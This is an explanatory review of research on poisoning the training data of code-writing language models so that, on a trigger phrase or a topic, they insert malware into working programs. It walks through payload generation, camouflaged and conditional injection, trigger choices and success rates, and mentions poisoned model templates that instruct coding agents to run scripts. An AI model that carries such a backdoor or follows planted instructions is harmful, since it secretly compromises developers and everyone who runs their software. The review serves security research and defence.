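# MalInstructCoder: poisoning the training data of coding models so that they write malware

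## What the paper set out to show

MalInstructCoder is a method for attacking language models that write program code. Md Imran Hossen and colleagues built it to find out whether someone who controls a small part of a model's training data can make the model insert malware into the programs it writes for other people. In one of the poisoned training examples they print, the request is for a short Python program that adds up the even numbers in a list. The function in the answer does this correctly, but it also contains a few lines that check whether the program is running on a live server and, if it is, silently change the firewall so that the attacker's machine can connect. A developer who tries the function on a laptop gets the right sum and sees nothing odd.

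### The terms

A Code LLM is a large language model trained mainly to write and explain program code. Examples include CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2, the three families that Hossen's group attacked. After its initial training on huge amounts of code, such a model is good at continuing a file but not very good at doing what a user asks. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on pairs of an instruction and a good response, such as "write a function that reverses a string" and a function that does it. Developers often get these pairs from elsewhere, which means trusting whoever put them together. Hossen's group took theirs from a public collection of more than 121,000 and kept 16,393 Python pairs after filtering.

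Data poisoning exploits that trust: the attacker puts harmful examples into training data to change what the model learns. He might publish a useful-looking set of 16,000 coding exercises in which 81 of the answers contain malicious code. If this works, the trained model has a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that it shows only when a trigger is present. In the even-numbers example, the trigger is an instruction to write clean and beautiful code, added to the request and ending in an odd tag. Without it, the same model should return a harmless function. The trigger can also be a whole kind of request, such as any question about managing files, with no special phrase needed. The payload is the short piece of malicious code included with the working answer. In the even-numbers example it is the firewall change; other payloads give the attacker a remote command line or copy data off the machine.

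### A backdoor that writes backdoors

The title of the 2025 version, *Double Backdoored*, plays on two meanings of "backdoor": hidden behaviour in a model, as machine-learning researchers use the word, and a hidden way into a program or machine, as computer security specialists use it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), who also poisoned coding models, used a footnote in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* to clarify that they meant the first. Hossen's group combines the two. Their backdoored model writes a backdoor into a piece of software, which then goes wherever the developer sends it. Deleting the model does not fix the programs it has already written.

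In February 2025, a month before the rewritten paper appeared, Schneier on Security's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) passed on a report from someone else who had tried the idea, spending a weekend training an open model, "BadSeek", to put backdoors into some of the code it writes.

Hossen and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "malware" broadly, for any harmful code. The term therefore includes a single line that weakens a firewall, as well as viruses and ransomware.

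### The attacks on code completion

Work on poisoning coding models started with code completion, where a model suggests the next stretch of code as the developer types. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained two completion models to suggest insecure settings by adding a few crafted files to their training data. One such setting was ECB, an encryption mode that leaks patterns because it turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext. In an attack on a model based on GPT-2, the probability that ECB was the top suggestion for an encryption mode rose from 0% to 100%. They could also target a particular project by tying the insecure suggestion to text that appears only in that project's files. In one such case, ECB became the top suggestion 73% of the time inside the project and almost never outside it.

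Getting the files into the training data did not look hard. Code completion models learned from popular public repositories, and online services sell stars, which measure a repository's popularity on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects. Schuster and colleagues found that about 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python.

A scanner that looks for known bad patterns could detect this attack, because the insecure code sat in plain view in the poisoned files. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, moved the code into comments and documentation text, which scanners usually ignore. In a second version, they also left part of it out of the training data, so that the model had to fill the gap from the developer's own code. This made the insecure code harder for the model to learn. With 0.2% of the training files poisoned, at least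 one of ten suggestions from a small model was insecure for about 41% of the relevant prompts when the documentation text contained all of the insecure code, and for about 20% when part of it was missing.

Yan and colleagues objected that even when the bad code is hidden in the training files, a scanner can still catch it in the model's suggestions to the developer. Their attack, CodeBreaker, uses GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code so that it keeps its weakness but detection tools don't flag it in either the training data or the model's output. They presented it in August 2024, between the two versions of Hossen's paper.

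### Vulnerable code and malicious code

In all of these experiments, the poisoned model produced vulnerable code, which does harm only if someone later finds its weakness in the finished product and exploits it. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, likewise write that software that takes in an insecure suggestion "may become exploitable in a later attack". MalInstructCoder instead tries to make models write malicious code, which does harm when it runs.

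Malicious code is not clearly worse than vulnerable code. It saves the attacker the step of exploiting a flaw, and it can harm the developer's own computer on the first test run. *Assessing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Code Large Language Models*, the April 2024 version of the work (Hossen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), points to tools that let people execute generated code directly on their devices, where it may run without anybody reading it. But vulnerable code is much easier to mistake for an accident. Schuster and colleagues picked mistakes that programmers already make, so a poisoned suggestion looks like ordinary carelessness, whereas code that opens a firewall in a program for adding up even numbers looks deliberate. A reviewer who reads malicious code is therefore more likely to spot the payload and conclude that the model itself is compromised.

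The line between vulnerable and malicious code is also a little blurred. The firewall payload runs by itself, but it only opens a hole that the attacker still has to use. The earlier groups also chose to stay with vulnerable code. Aghakhani and colleagues define a payload as a crafted snippet of code, and they note that their method could, under certain conditions, get a model to produce any code the attacker wants. They tested insecure code "for concreteness". Extending the attack to malicious code had therefore been possible for some time, and MalInstructCoder is useful more for trying it and measuring the result than for the idea itself.

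### What is new in it

In April 2024 Hossen and colleagues claimed that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to systematically explore how an attacker can exploit instruction tuning in models that generate code. The claim depends partly on the word "systematically", because a 2023 attack called Virtual Prompt Injection had already used poisoned instruction data to make a model add a fixed line to its Python answers, though the line only printed a harmless message. Hossen's group discusses that result and seems fair in calling it a limited test on a general-purpose model, with no realistic harmful code.

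The 2025 version makes its case partly with a table that compares the attack with its predecessors feature by feature, and this part of the case is weaker. The table marks Schuster and colleagues "No" for implicit triggers, meaning triggers that need no special phrase. Yet Schuster and colleagues built their attack on such triggers. They explain that a poisoner cannot control what the developer types, and so has to find triggers in the places where developers already make security choices, such as when choosing an encryption mode. The entry could be defended if "implicit" referred only to requests in plain language, which a completion model does not normally receive, but then the column would show a difference between products and little about the attacks.

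The "No" entries for CodeBreaker are doubtful for similar reasons. One of several triggers that Yan and colleagues tried was an import line that people who build websites with Flask, a Python toolkit, would typically write anyway. Yan's group also had a language model rewrite their payloads automatically, in repeated rounds. MalInstructCoder still automates more, because CodeBreaker starts from a known vulnerability and disguises it, while Hossen's group has a language model write the original payloads, more than 14,000 of them, and gives each poisoned answer a different one. The poisoned model therefore has to learn the general habit of adding something harmful, whereas the earlier attacks taught models to repeat particular insecure code.

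The older attacks had better triggers in one respect than MalInstructCoder's fixed-phrase variant, which works only if the phrase appears in a prompt that the victim writes. The variant triggered by a type of request does not have this problem. Rubel and colleagues argue that users of code models will not add a trigger themselves, so a sensible attacker picks something already in their files, such as a licence notice. *Poison with Style*, a 2026 conference paper, also criticises attacks that assume an adversary can plant words in developers' prompts. It uses the developer's own coding style as the trigger, and its payloads are again vulnerable code.

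*A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger* (Wu and Sang, 2024) also dealt with malicious payloads. It described an attack in which a coding model injects malicious code when triggered by the user's behaviour. It appeared in August 2024, four months after the first version of Hossen's paper and seven months before the second. Hossen's claim to novelty is therefore narrower than the table suggests, but the paper was still an early and fairly large test of whether instruction-tuned Code LLMs will learn, from a small number of poisoned examples, to write varied code that does harm when run.

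### Two versions

The first version is dated 29 April 2024 and calls the framework EvilInstructCoder. Its four authors were Hossen and Xiali Hei of the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Yinzhi Cao of Johns Hopkins University. The March 2025 version is titled *Double Backdoored* and calls the framework MalInstructCoder. Some of the authors and much of the content had changed.

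The largest change is to the attack without a trigger phrase, which had no target in 2024. Hossen and colleagues imagined an attacker who owns the model, poisons every training answer and then releases the model to the public, perhaps through a free code editor extension. This worked, but when they poisoned only a tenth of the answers, chosen at random, the model seldom produced malicious code. They attributed this to the payloads following no pattern the model could learn, and predicted that an attack aimed at particular samples or situations would work better.

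The 2025 version follows that suggestion. The authors poison only answers to requests about managing an operating system. When they poison 1% of the training data, roughly three quarters or more of the answers to such requests contain a payload. They also assume a much weaker and more believable attacker, an outsider who contributes some of the data but takes no part in the training. That change matters at least as much as the success rate, because someone who already owns the model has little need for a subtle attack.

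The rewrite also added results for disguised payloads and for payloads that wait for set conditions. The first version had described both techniques but had not reported separate results for them. The rewrite added larger models, up to 34 billion parameters, and a test of one defence, a filter on the training data. The first version had called for defences but tested none.

For the fixed-phrase attack on the three smaller models, the success rates in the 2024 and 2025 versions are identical to the decimal, although the 2024 text describes drawing a hundred answers per problem and the 2025 text describes ten. The authors probably carried the old results over, so it is unclear how many answers the rates are based on.

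Both versions are preprints. The 2024 manuscript still has the publisher's template text where the conference name should go. In the 2025 version, the authors promise to put their code, data and evaluation scripts on GitHub "upon acceptance", so the paper had not yet been accepted and the materials were not yet public. Another group could rebuild the experiment from the base models, clean training pairs and test problems, which are publicly available, but could not inspect the poisoned examples that Hossen's group used or their models' answers.

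## How poisoned examples teach a model to add malicious code

### One example through the pipeline

Each pair in the training data consists of a prompt, p, and an answer, c. In one pair from Hossen and colleagues' *Double Backdoored*, p asks for the total size of all the files in the current directory, and c is a short Python script that adds up the sizes and prints the result. The attacker wants a new answer, c′, that prints the same total and also does something harmful. Poisoning a classifier, such as a spam filter, can be easier because the attacker may only need to change a label from "spam" to "not spam". To poison a coding model this way, the attacker has to edit dozens of working programs without breaking them. Hossen's group automated the editing with two language models.

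The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write the payloads. They gave it a small set of examples that open a remote command line, tamper with user accounts or copy data off the machine, and asked for many more of the same kind that would work without extra software libraries where possible. They discarded any longer than five lines, because a short block is less likely to look suspicious, and any that were invalid, incomplete or too similar to others, which left more than 14,000.

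GPT-4 Turbo then merged c with one payload, I. Hossen's group write this as c′ = O(c, I), where O is the merging model. In the file-size script, the payload downloads and installs a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the operating system, while the script still gives the user the right total.

The researchers filter the payloads but don't describe running each c′ to check that it still does its original job, so they seem to rely on GPT-4 Turbo for that. A few broken answers would probably not hurt the attack much, but they might make a careful buyer of the data suspicious.

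### Direct, camouflaged and ambient injection

GPT-4 Turbo returned three versions of each answer. In direct injection, it added the payload openly. The rootkit lines in the file-size script follow the working code, where anyone who reads to the end will see them.

Camouflaged injection disguises the payload as ordinary code. In one printed example, the user requests a script that reports how busy the processor is. The script does this, then calls a function whose name and comments suggest further monitoring but which opens a link to a malicious program. Other disguises include misleading variable names, less familiar ways of writing the same command, and conditions that look meaningful but always give the same result. In another example, the payload contains an encoded file path, so a reader can't tell at a glance what it opens.

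Ambient injection adds a payload that stays inactive until a condition is met, such as a particular software version, system setting or user action. The firewall payload in the even-numbers function, for example, waits for a live server.

Hossen and colleagues write that direct and camouflaged payloads run immediately, unlike ambient ones, which wait for a condition. But their camouflaged example also waits for a condition, since it opens the link only when the processor is more than 70% busy. The categories depend on how GPT-4 Turbo interpreted its instructions, so comparisons between them are probably a bit rough.

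### The two attacks, defined

The two attacks differ in which prompts the attacker pairs with the poisoned answers.

In the clean prompt poisoning attack, each poisoned pair is (pₜ, c′), where pₜ is any request about managing an operating system. Hossen's group narrowed this to file system operations, process management, network configuration and automation. They had GPT-3.5 write requests of these kinds along with harmless answers, and then put payloads into the answers. If Pₜ is the set of all such requests, the poisoned model M′ should behave as follows:

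M′(p) = y′ if p is in Pₜ

M′(p) = y otherwise

Here y is a harmless answer that does what the user asked, and y′ is an answer that also does what the user asked but contains malicious code.

In the backdoor attack, each poisoned pair is (p ⊕ T, c′). T is the fixed phrase about clean and beautiful code, and ⊕ means that the attacker joins it to the end of an ordinary prompt. The definition is nearly the same:

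M′(p) = y′ if p contains T

M′(p) = y otherwise

Both definitions describe the attacker's goal, which real models only approximate. The definition based on T is more exact, because a text search can settle whether a prompt contains T, while no such test exists for Pₜ. For example, a request for a web page that saves uploaded photos to a folder might or might not count as a file system operation. The attacker never specifies which requests count, so the boundary the model learns depends on its training examples.

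The usual terms don't quite describe the clean prompt attack either. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) separates backdoor attacks, which need a trigger, from poisoning attacks, which have no explicit trigger and affect ordinary prompts. The clean prompt attack affects only one kind of ordinary prompt, and Hossen's group say it can be thought of as a backdoor with an implicit trigger.

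### Why a few examples are enough

In the main test of the fixed phrase, 81 of roughly 16,000 training examples were poisoned, and the model was trained on the full set three times. So few examples can still affect the model because training gives a lot of weight to unexpected text.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make each piece of the given answer more probable. Suppose the model assigns a high probability to the answer ending after the working file-size script. In c′, the answer continues with the payload. If the model gave that continuation a probability of one in 10,000, its error there, usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability, is about 9.2. For a word to which it gave a 95% probability, the error is about 0.05. The start of a payload therefore changes the model much more than a line of ordinary code does.

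The model could reduce this error by adding a payload to every answer, but then it would be wrong on the thousands of clean examples, where the answer ends without one. It does best on both kinds of example by relying on something that the poisoned prompts share and the clean ones lack. T is ideal because the same words appear in all 81 poisoned prompts and nowhere else. A shared topic is a less precise signal, but the model can still recognise it. The random poisoning that Hossen's group tried in 2024 had neither signal, which is probably why it mostly failed.

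The poisoned examples teach the model to add malicious code unasked when it sees the trigger. They don't need to teach it how to write malware. Hossen and colleagues found that clean versions of the same models would often add a malicious snippet if someone plainly asked for one. Some evidence from a different setting also suggests that triggers draw on abilities a model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters with a hidden trigger that makes them switch language, and found that the trigger activates some of the same internal components as ordinary French or German text. However, those models acquired their backdoors in pre-training, and switching language is a much simpler behaviour than writing a payload.

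#### What varies and what stays the same

Each poisoned answer contains a different payload, so the model has to learn the general behavior of adding malicious code. Hossen's group say that varying the payloads makes the attack harder to carry out than using a fixed set, but lets them cover a wider range of threats.

In the main experiments, every poisoned answer ended with a payload between the same pair of marker tags, which the researchers added to make the results easier to analyse. Whether the model adds malicious code therefore depends largely on whether it stops after the working code or writes the opening tag. A real attacker would not want to label malware this way, and the pattern would probably be harder to learn without the tags. It is also unclear how far the learned behaviour generalises, because the attack success rate counts any malicious code and doesn't distinguish new payloads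 from copies of the 81 in the training data.

#### What the clean examples do

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples can strengthen the poison. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

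Their explanation is a simple regression. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so nothing in those examples shows which of them the German goes with. Clean examples contain the task without the German, which rules the task out. With m poisoned examples and n clean ones of the same kind, the strength of the link to the trigger is:

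L = 1 / (1 + k/m + k/(a + n))

The constants a and k stand for how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues assume that k is much larger because the trigger is only a small part of the prompt. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and k = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L rises from about 0.03 with no clean examples to about 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. In the same regression, the link to the task falls from about 0.96 to about 0.01.

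For a coding model, the task is writing a program and the trigger is T. If every training example were poisoned, the model would mostly link malicious code to programming in general and add it to every program. The clean examples, which the victim supplies, make the model link malicious code to T instead, as the attacker wants. Clarke's group call the regression a simplified hypothesis and did not test it on malicious code. Their number lists are also a much weaker signal than a visible payload, which may be why the German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples and Hossen's needed only 81.

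### What the attacker controls

In Hossen's threat model, the attacker supplies training data and can alter a small number of examples, but doesn't choose the model, see its weights or take part in training. The final dataset combines n clean examples with the attacker's m poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate is α = m/(m + n).

The attacker chooses m but usually has no control over n. If success depended on α, the poisoned share, a buyer could protect himself by mixing in more clean data from elsewhere. Hossen's experiments don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more, because the total stayed about the same and both rose together. Other work suggests that the number often matters more. Clarke and colleagues cite a finding by Souly's group that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training in models from 600 million to 13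 billion parameters, however much clean data there was. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) adds that Souly's group saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning. But Clarke's group also cite an exception, an attack on human preference data, which developers use to teach models what people like. That attack failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

A data supplier also doesn't know how the buyer will train the model. Hossen's group tried three families of models but used much the same training method for all of them. In one of Clarke's experiments, the German backdoor didn't form when a more basic optimiser (the algorithm that updates the model's weights) replaced the usual one. I expect a visible payload to be less fragile, but nobody seems to have checked.

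Hossen and colleagues also describe a stronger attacker, who distributes the poisoned model himself. He could upload it to a site such as Hugging Face, offer it through a cheap or free online service, or publish a code editor extension that sends the developer's requests to a model he runs. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), likewise treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) as ways to run malicious code through coding agents.

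Criminals can use extensions to attack developers. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reported that someone had published a fake extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. It gathered information about the developer's machine and tried to open a hidden connection to it. The extension was ordinary malware and involved no poisoned model, which points to a weakness in the stronger version of the threat. An attacker who can get a developer to install an extension can attack the machine directly, so a poisoned model is useful mainly for getting into the software that the developer ships to others.

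### Who puts the phrase in the prompt?

Hossen's group chose the trigger T so that it would not raise suspicion, but they don't explain in their threat model how it gets into another person's prompt. In the experiments, they added T to the prompts themselves.

A developer is very unlikely to type the whole phrase, including the tag, by chance, but might type something close to it, since many people ask for clean code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that backdoored versions of two general-purpose chat models also responded to trigger words other than the ones used to plant the backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If MalInstructCoder's models behave the same way, they would sometimes produce malware for people the attacker never meant to reach. Hossen's baseline tests leave the phrase out entirely,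 so they don't show whether similar phrases trigger the backdoor.

The attacker could also get T into the prompt through text that the assistant reads while it works, such as a comment in a public code library. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) lists this kind of untrusted context as a third place where malicious input can enter a coding model, besides the training data and the developer's prompt. Hossen's group did not test this route.

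Someone who distributes the model could more easily add T to every prompt through the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt before the model sees it. Models that run on a user's own computer often come with one. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times, that the security firm malspark found in a scan of 3.27 million public repositories. In three of them, whenever the user typed "What is", the template added an instruction for coding agents to download and run a script. These attackers didn't need a trained backdoor, because the template could insert the harmful instruction directly.

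So the fixed phrase does not fit well with the attacker that Hossen's group assumes. A data supplier has no obvious way to deliver the phrase, and a distributor can deliver it but has simpler attacks available.

### Formatting style as the trigger

Khang Tran and colleagues raise a similar objection in *Poison with Style*. They focus on code completion, where the editor builds the prompt from a template and the code the developer has already written. An attacker's phrase is unlikely to appear naturally in such a prompt, and they think tampering with the template or the code to insert one would take a lot of effort and be impractical.

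Tran's group instead uses the code's layout as the trigger. Many Python developers run an automatic formatter, which rearranges spacing and line breaks according to fixed rules. Of the 100 most popular Python repositories the group looked at, 68% require contributors to follow a set style. The group mostly used the style of the formatter Yapf, the most distinctive of the five they tried. The developer applies the trigger every time he saves a file, so the attacker never has to touch the prompt.

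The researchers poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller Qwen model. In their main result, the poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder left out proper input checks in 95% of cases when the surrounding code was in Yapf style and in 3% when it was not. Telling the model to write secure code made no difference.

The 95% comes from synthetic test programs. On real scripts picked at random, the figure was 47%, and it was only 1% for another flaw, which lets attackers tamper with database queries. Part of the drop may be because a random script offers few chances to introduce a particular flaw. Using a fixed phrase as the trigger did worse on the same random scripts, at 7% for the input-checking flaw, but both triggers reached about 91% on real scripts chosen for their relevance to that flaw. The argument for using formatting therefore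 depends more on how the trigger reaches the model than on how well it works once there.

Tran and colleagues' attack also requires a more powerful attacker. They first trained the model on more than 100,000 real scripts to recognise formatting styles, and then on about 20,000 examples for the input-checking flaw, half of them poisoned. A data supplier who slips 81 examples into someone else's dataset could not do this. Their attacker trains the whole model and publishes it with prompt templates, which could themselves contain a fixed phrase. The objection is a good one against a data supplier, but it has less force against this attacker.

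### What the clean prompt attack gains and gives up

The clean prompt attack largely avoids the problem, because users supply the trigger themselves and the attacker only has to contribute training data. It matches the threat model in Hossen's paper better than the other attacks discussed here. The choice of topic probably also helps, because scripts that manage an operating system often run system commands, so a payload that does the same looks less out of place.

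A topic trigger gives the attacker less control over who receives malicious code than a secret phrase, which can in principle keep the model harmless until it reaches a particular victim. Everyone who makes a request on that topic may get malicious code, including the model's developers when they test it and any security researcher who tries it. A test made up of general programming puzzles could miss the problem, but a handful of everyday questions about files would probably expose it. The more people use the model, the sooner somebody is likely to notice.

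Wu and Sang chose the sentence "I cannot write code." as a trigger because a user might well type it and because it picks out people who are unlikely to read the answer critically. They trained models on up to ten phrasings of this sentence and tested them on five others. The attack worked better on the new phrasings as the number of training phrasings grew, but 20% of the data was poisoned in those tests. They also tested the original sentence alone with 1% of the data poisoned, using the same public collection as Hossen's group, and the success rate ranged from 0% to 58% across five models. The payloads and measurements differ too much for a direct comparison with MalInstructCoder, but a data supplier could not count on the attack working with only 1% poisoned.

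## What the experiments measured and found

### Models, tests and the success rate

Hossen and colleagues ran their main experiments on CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and StarCoder2 7B, which each have about 7 billion parameters. They repeated many of the experiments on four larger models from the same families. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than the coding models people use in late 2026, so the success rates may not apply to newer models.

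The researchers trained each model for three epochs, or passes through the data, on about 16,393 Python examples, including the poisoned ones. They used QLoRA, which compresses the original model, keeps its weights fixed and trains only a small set of added weights. The training needed one machine with four A100 graphics processors. A fairly small company could rent such a machine and might well train on data it found online.

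MalInstructCoder tested the backdoor attack by adding the trigger phrase to the 164 Python problems in HumanEval. Each problem gives the start of a function and a description of what it should do. For the clean prompt attack, it used 200 new requests about managing an operating system, chosen so that their wording did not overlap too much with the training requests. It drew ten answers to each prompt, and GPT-3.5, the LLM judge, labeled each answer as normal or malicious.

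They turned these labels into an attack success rate, ASR@k. It copies pass@k, the measure of correct answers that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval:

ASR@k = E[1 − C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of answers to a prompt, t is how many of them are malicious, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and E is the average over all prompts. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random are all harmless. If 3 of 10 answers are malicious, a single pick is harmless 7 times in 10, so ASR@1 is 0.30. For five picks, 21 of the 252 possible sets contain only harmless answers, so ASR@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, would give 0.83, but Chen and colleagues showed that it underestimates the rate on average.

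ASR@1 is the share of answers that the judge labels malicious, and the 2025 results use it throughout. The 2024 version also reported ASR@10, and those figures suggest that n, the number of answers per problem, was probably 10 rather than the 100 stated in the 2024 text. If n and k are both 10, each problem scores 1 when any answer is malicious and 0 otherwise, so the average has to be a whole number of problems out of 164. The exact ASR@10 figures all fit this: 4.9% is 8 problems, 7.3% is 12 and 34.8% is 57. With 100 answers per problem, most of the figures would fall between whole numbers of problems.

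### Results with openly added payloads

The main results use direct injection, with the payload in plain view at the end of the answer.

| Model | Clean prompt attack, 162 poisoned examples (1%) | Backdoor attack, 81 poisoned examples (0.5%) | Backdoored model without the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.7% | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.5% | 81.7% | 0.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 84.9% | 76.9% | 0.5% |

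Without the phrase, the backdoored models behaved much like clean ones, for which the judge labelled 0.5% to 1.2% of answers malicious. With the phrase, at least one of ten answers to every HumanEval problem was malicious. These results don't show how the phrase would get into a real developer's prompt, a problem that *Poison with Style* tries to avoid.

The models from the clean prompt attack also gave few malicious answers to requests outside the target category, with 0.9% to 1.1% labelled malicious. This was an easy test because the requests were HumanEval problems, which have almost nothing to do with operating systems. It doesn't show how the models respond to requests that involve files or networks only in a minor way.

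Hossen's group also directly asked clean versions of the models to add a malicious snippet. The three models did so in 77.4%, 81.2% and 56.9% of answers, in the order of the table. The researchers call this an estimated upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, but all three backdoored models exceeded it, DeepSeek-Coder by only half a percentage point. The comparison is more useful as a sign that the trigger phrase works at least as reliably as a plain request.

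### How few examples are enough

Both attacks became more reliable as the number of poisoned examples increased. At a 5% poisoning rate, or about 820 examples, the clean prompt attack succeeded more than 94% of the time on all three models. The backdoor attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on all three at 3%, or about 490 examples. With only 81 examples, the clean prompt attack still succeeded about 79% of the time on CodeLlama, 60% on DeepSeek-Coder and 72% on StarCoder2. The backdoor attack did better with the same number of examples, probably because a fixed phrase is easier to learn than a topic, although the two attacks were also tested on different prompts.

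A different attack also worked with about 81 poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of clean data separately from the amount of poison. In one experiment, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 answer in German whenever a question contained their trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest of these datasets and 0.09% of the largest. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern when they trained it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. From curves fitted to these results, they estimate that the number needed barely grows with the dataset's size, roughly as the logarithm of its logarithm.

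The 81 poisoned examples in MalInstructCoder seem a fairly ordinary number. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which attacked models that describe code in plain language, achieved a success rate above 80% with 20 poisoned examples in 300,000. If the same holds for models that write code, the 0.5% figure overstates the attack's difficulty. The same 81 examples might work in the full public collection of more than 121,000, where they would be less than 0.1% of the data.

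The counts aren't fully comparable, though, because Hossen's models were trained on each poisoned example three times, while Souly and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on each one once. Souly's group also warn that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones might need more data. Adding a different piece of malicious code each time is more complex than switching to German, so Hossen's result is some evidence that complex behaviours don't need much more data. But the marker tags around every payload probably made the behaviour easier to learn.

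The effect of model size is less clear. In the clean prompt attack, CodeLlama 34B was the most vulnerable of its family at over 89%, and the 33B DeepSeek-Coder was more vulnerable than the 6.7B one, but StarCoder2 showed the opposite pattern. The backdoor attack succeeded most often on the middle-sized CodeLlama, at 90.5%. Hossen's group report that larger models were generally more susceptible to the clean prompt attack at other poisoning rates, but found no consistent trend for the backdoor attack.

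Hossen's group also halved the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, for the models with 15 billion parameters or more. This could have a large effect on the results, because when Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate in steps to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of examples needed for the German backdoor rose from 20 to 90. The only comparison of sizes at the same learning rate is between CodeLlama 7B and 13B, where the larger model was slightly less vulnerable to the clean prompt attack and slightly more vulnerable to the backdoor attack. Hossen's group report no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

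### Hidden payloads are less predictable

The range in the 2025 abstract, roughly 75% to 86%, covers only direct injection. A real attacker would probably prefer a payload that a reviewer might miss. The next table gives the backdoor attack's results with camouflaged and ambient payloads, along with pass@1, the share of answers that pass HumanEval's unit tests.

| Model | Success, camouflaged | Success, ambient | pass@1, clean model | pass@1, camouflaged | pass@1, ambient |
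|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 44.3% | 82.4% | 41.5% | 37.6% | 32.9% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 76.3% | 95.4% | 47.4% | 41.8% | 36.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 87.1% | 94.6% | 55.4% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 57.6% | 63.9% | 58.6% | 51.6% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 84.1% | 80.7% | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 76.4% | 58.4% | 44.1% | 42.3% | 41.0% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 38.4% | 73.8% | 58.2% | 51.9% | 48.2% |

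Success rates ranged from 38.4% to 95.4%. Disguising the payload roughly halved the rate for CodeLlama 7B, but attacks on CodeLlama 13B succeeded more often with ambient payloads than with direct ones. The clean prompt attack's success rate varied less, from 61.8% to 82.7% across both kinds of hidden payload.

Hossen and colleagues describe hidden payloads as slightly less effective and suggest that their more complicated structure is harder to learn. The drop is slight for the clean prompt attack, but not for the backdoor attack on several of these models. The figures may also be low partly because the judge missed some payloads that the model wrote. Either way, a data supplier who doesn't know which model the buyer will train can't predict how well a disguised backdoor will work.

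### Why targeting matters

In 2024, Hossen and colleagues tried an untargeted attack, which put payloads in randomly chosen training answers. It needed far more poisoned examples. When every training answer was poisoned, 96.6% to 98.2% of the models' answers were malicious. Success rates were low when 10% of the training answers, or roughly 1,600 examples, were poisoned. With 50% poisoned, they reached about 48% for CodeLlama, 42% for StarCoder2 and 31% for DeepSeek-Coder.

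Those results make sense if the models learned the data fairly well. When half of the training answers contain a payload and nothing in the prompts shows which half, a model that matches the data will put a payload in about half of its answers to new prompts. The success rate of an untargeted attack should therefore be at most about the share of the training data that is poisoned. This limit doesn't apply to a targeted attack, because almost every example with the phrase, or about the chosen topic, contains a payload. This is how 162 targeted examples could work better than 1,600 random ones.

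Hossen's group also compared the clean prompt attack with two earlier methods. One is AutoPoison, from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The attacker takes an ordinary instruction, adds an order such as "mention this brand", and has a language model answer the combined prompt. The attacker then adds the original instruction, without the order, and the altered answer to the training data. Shu's group picked the instructions at random and tested the method on brand mentions and needless refusals, but not on code, at poisoning rates of 1% to 10%.

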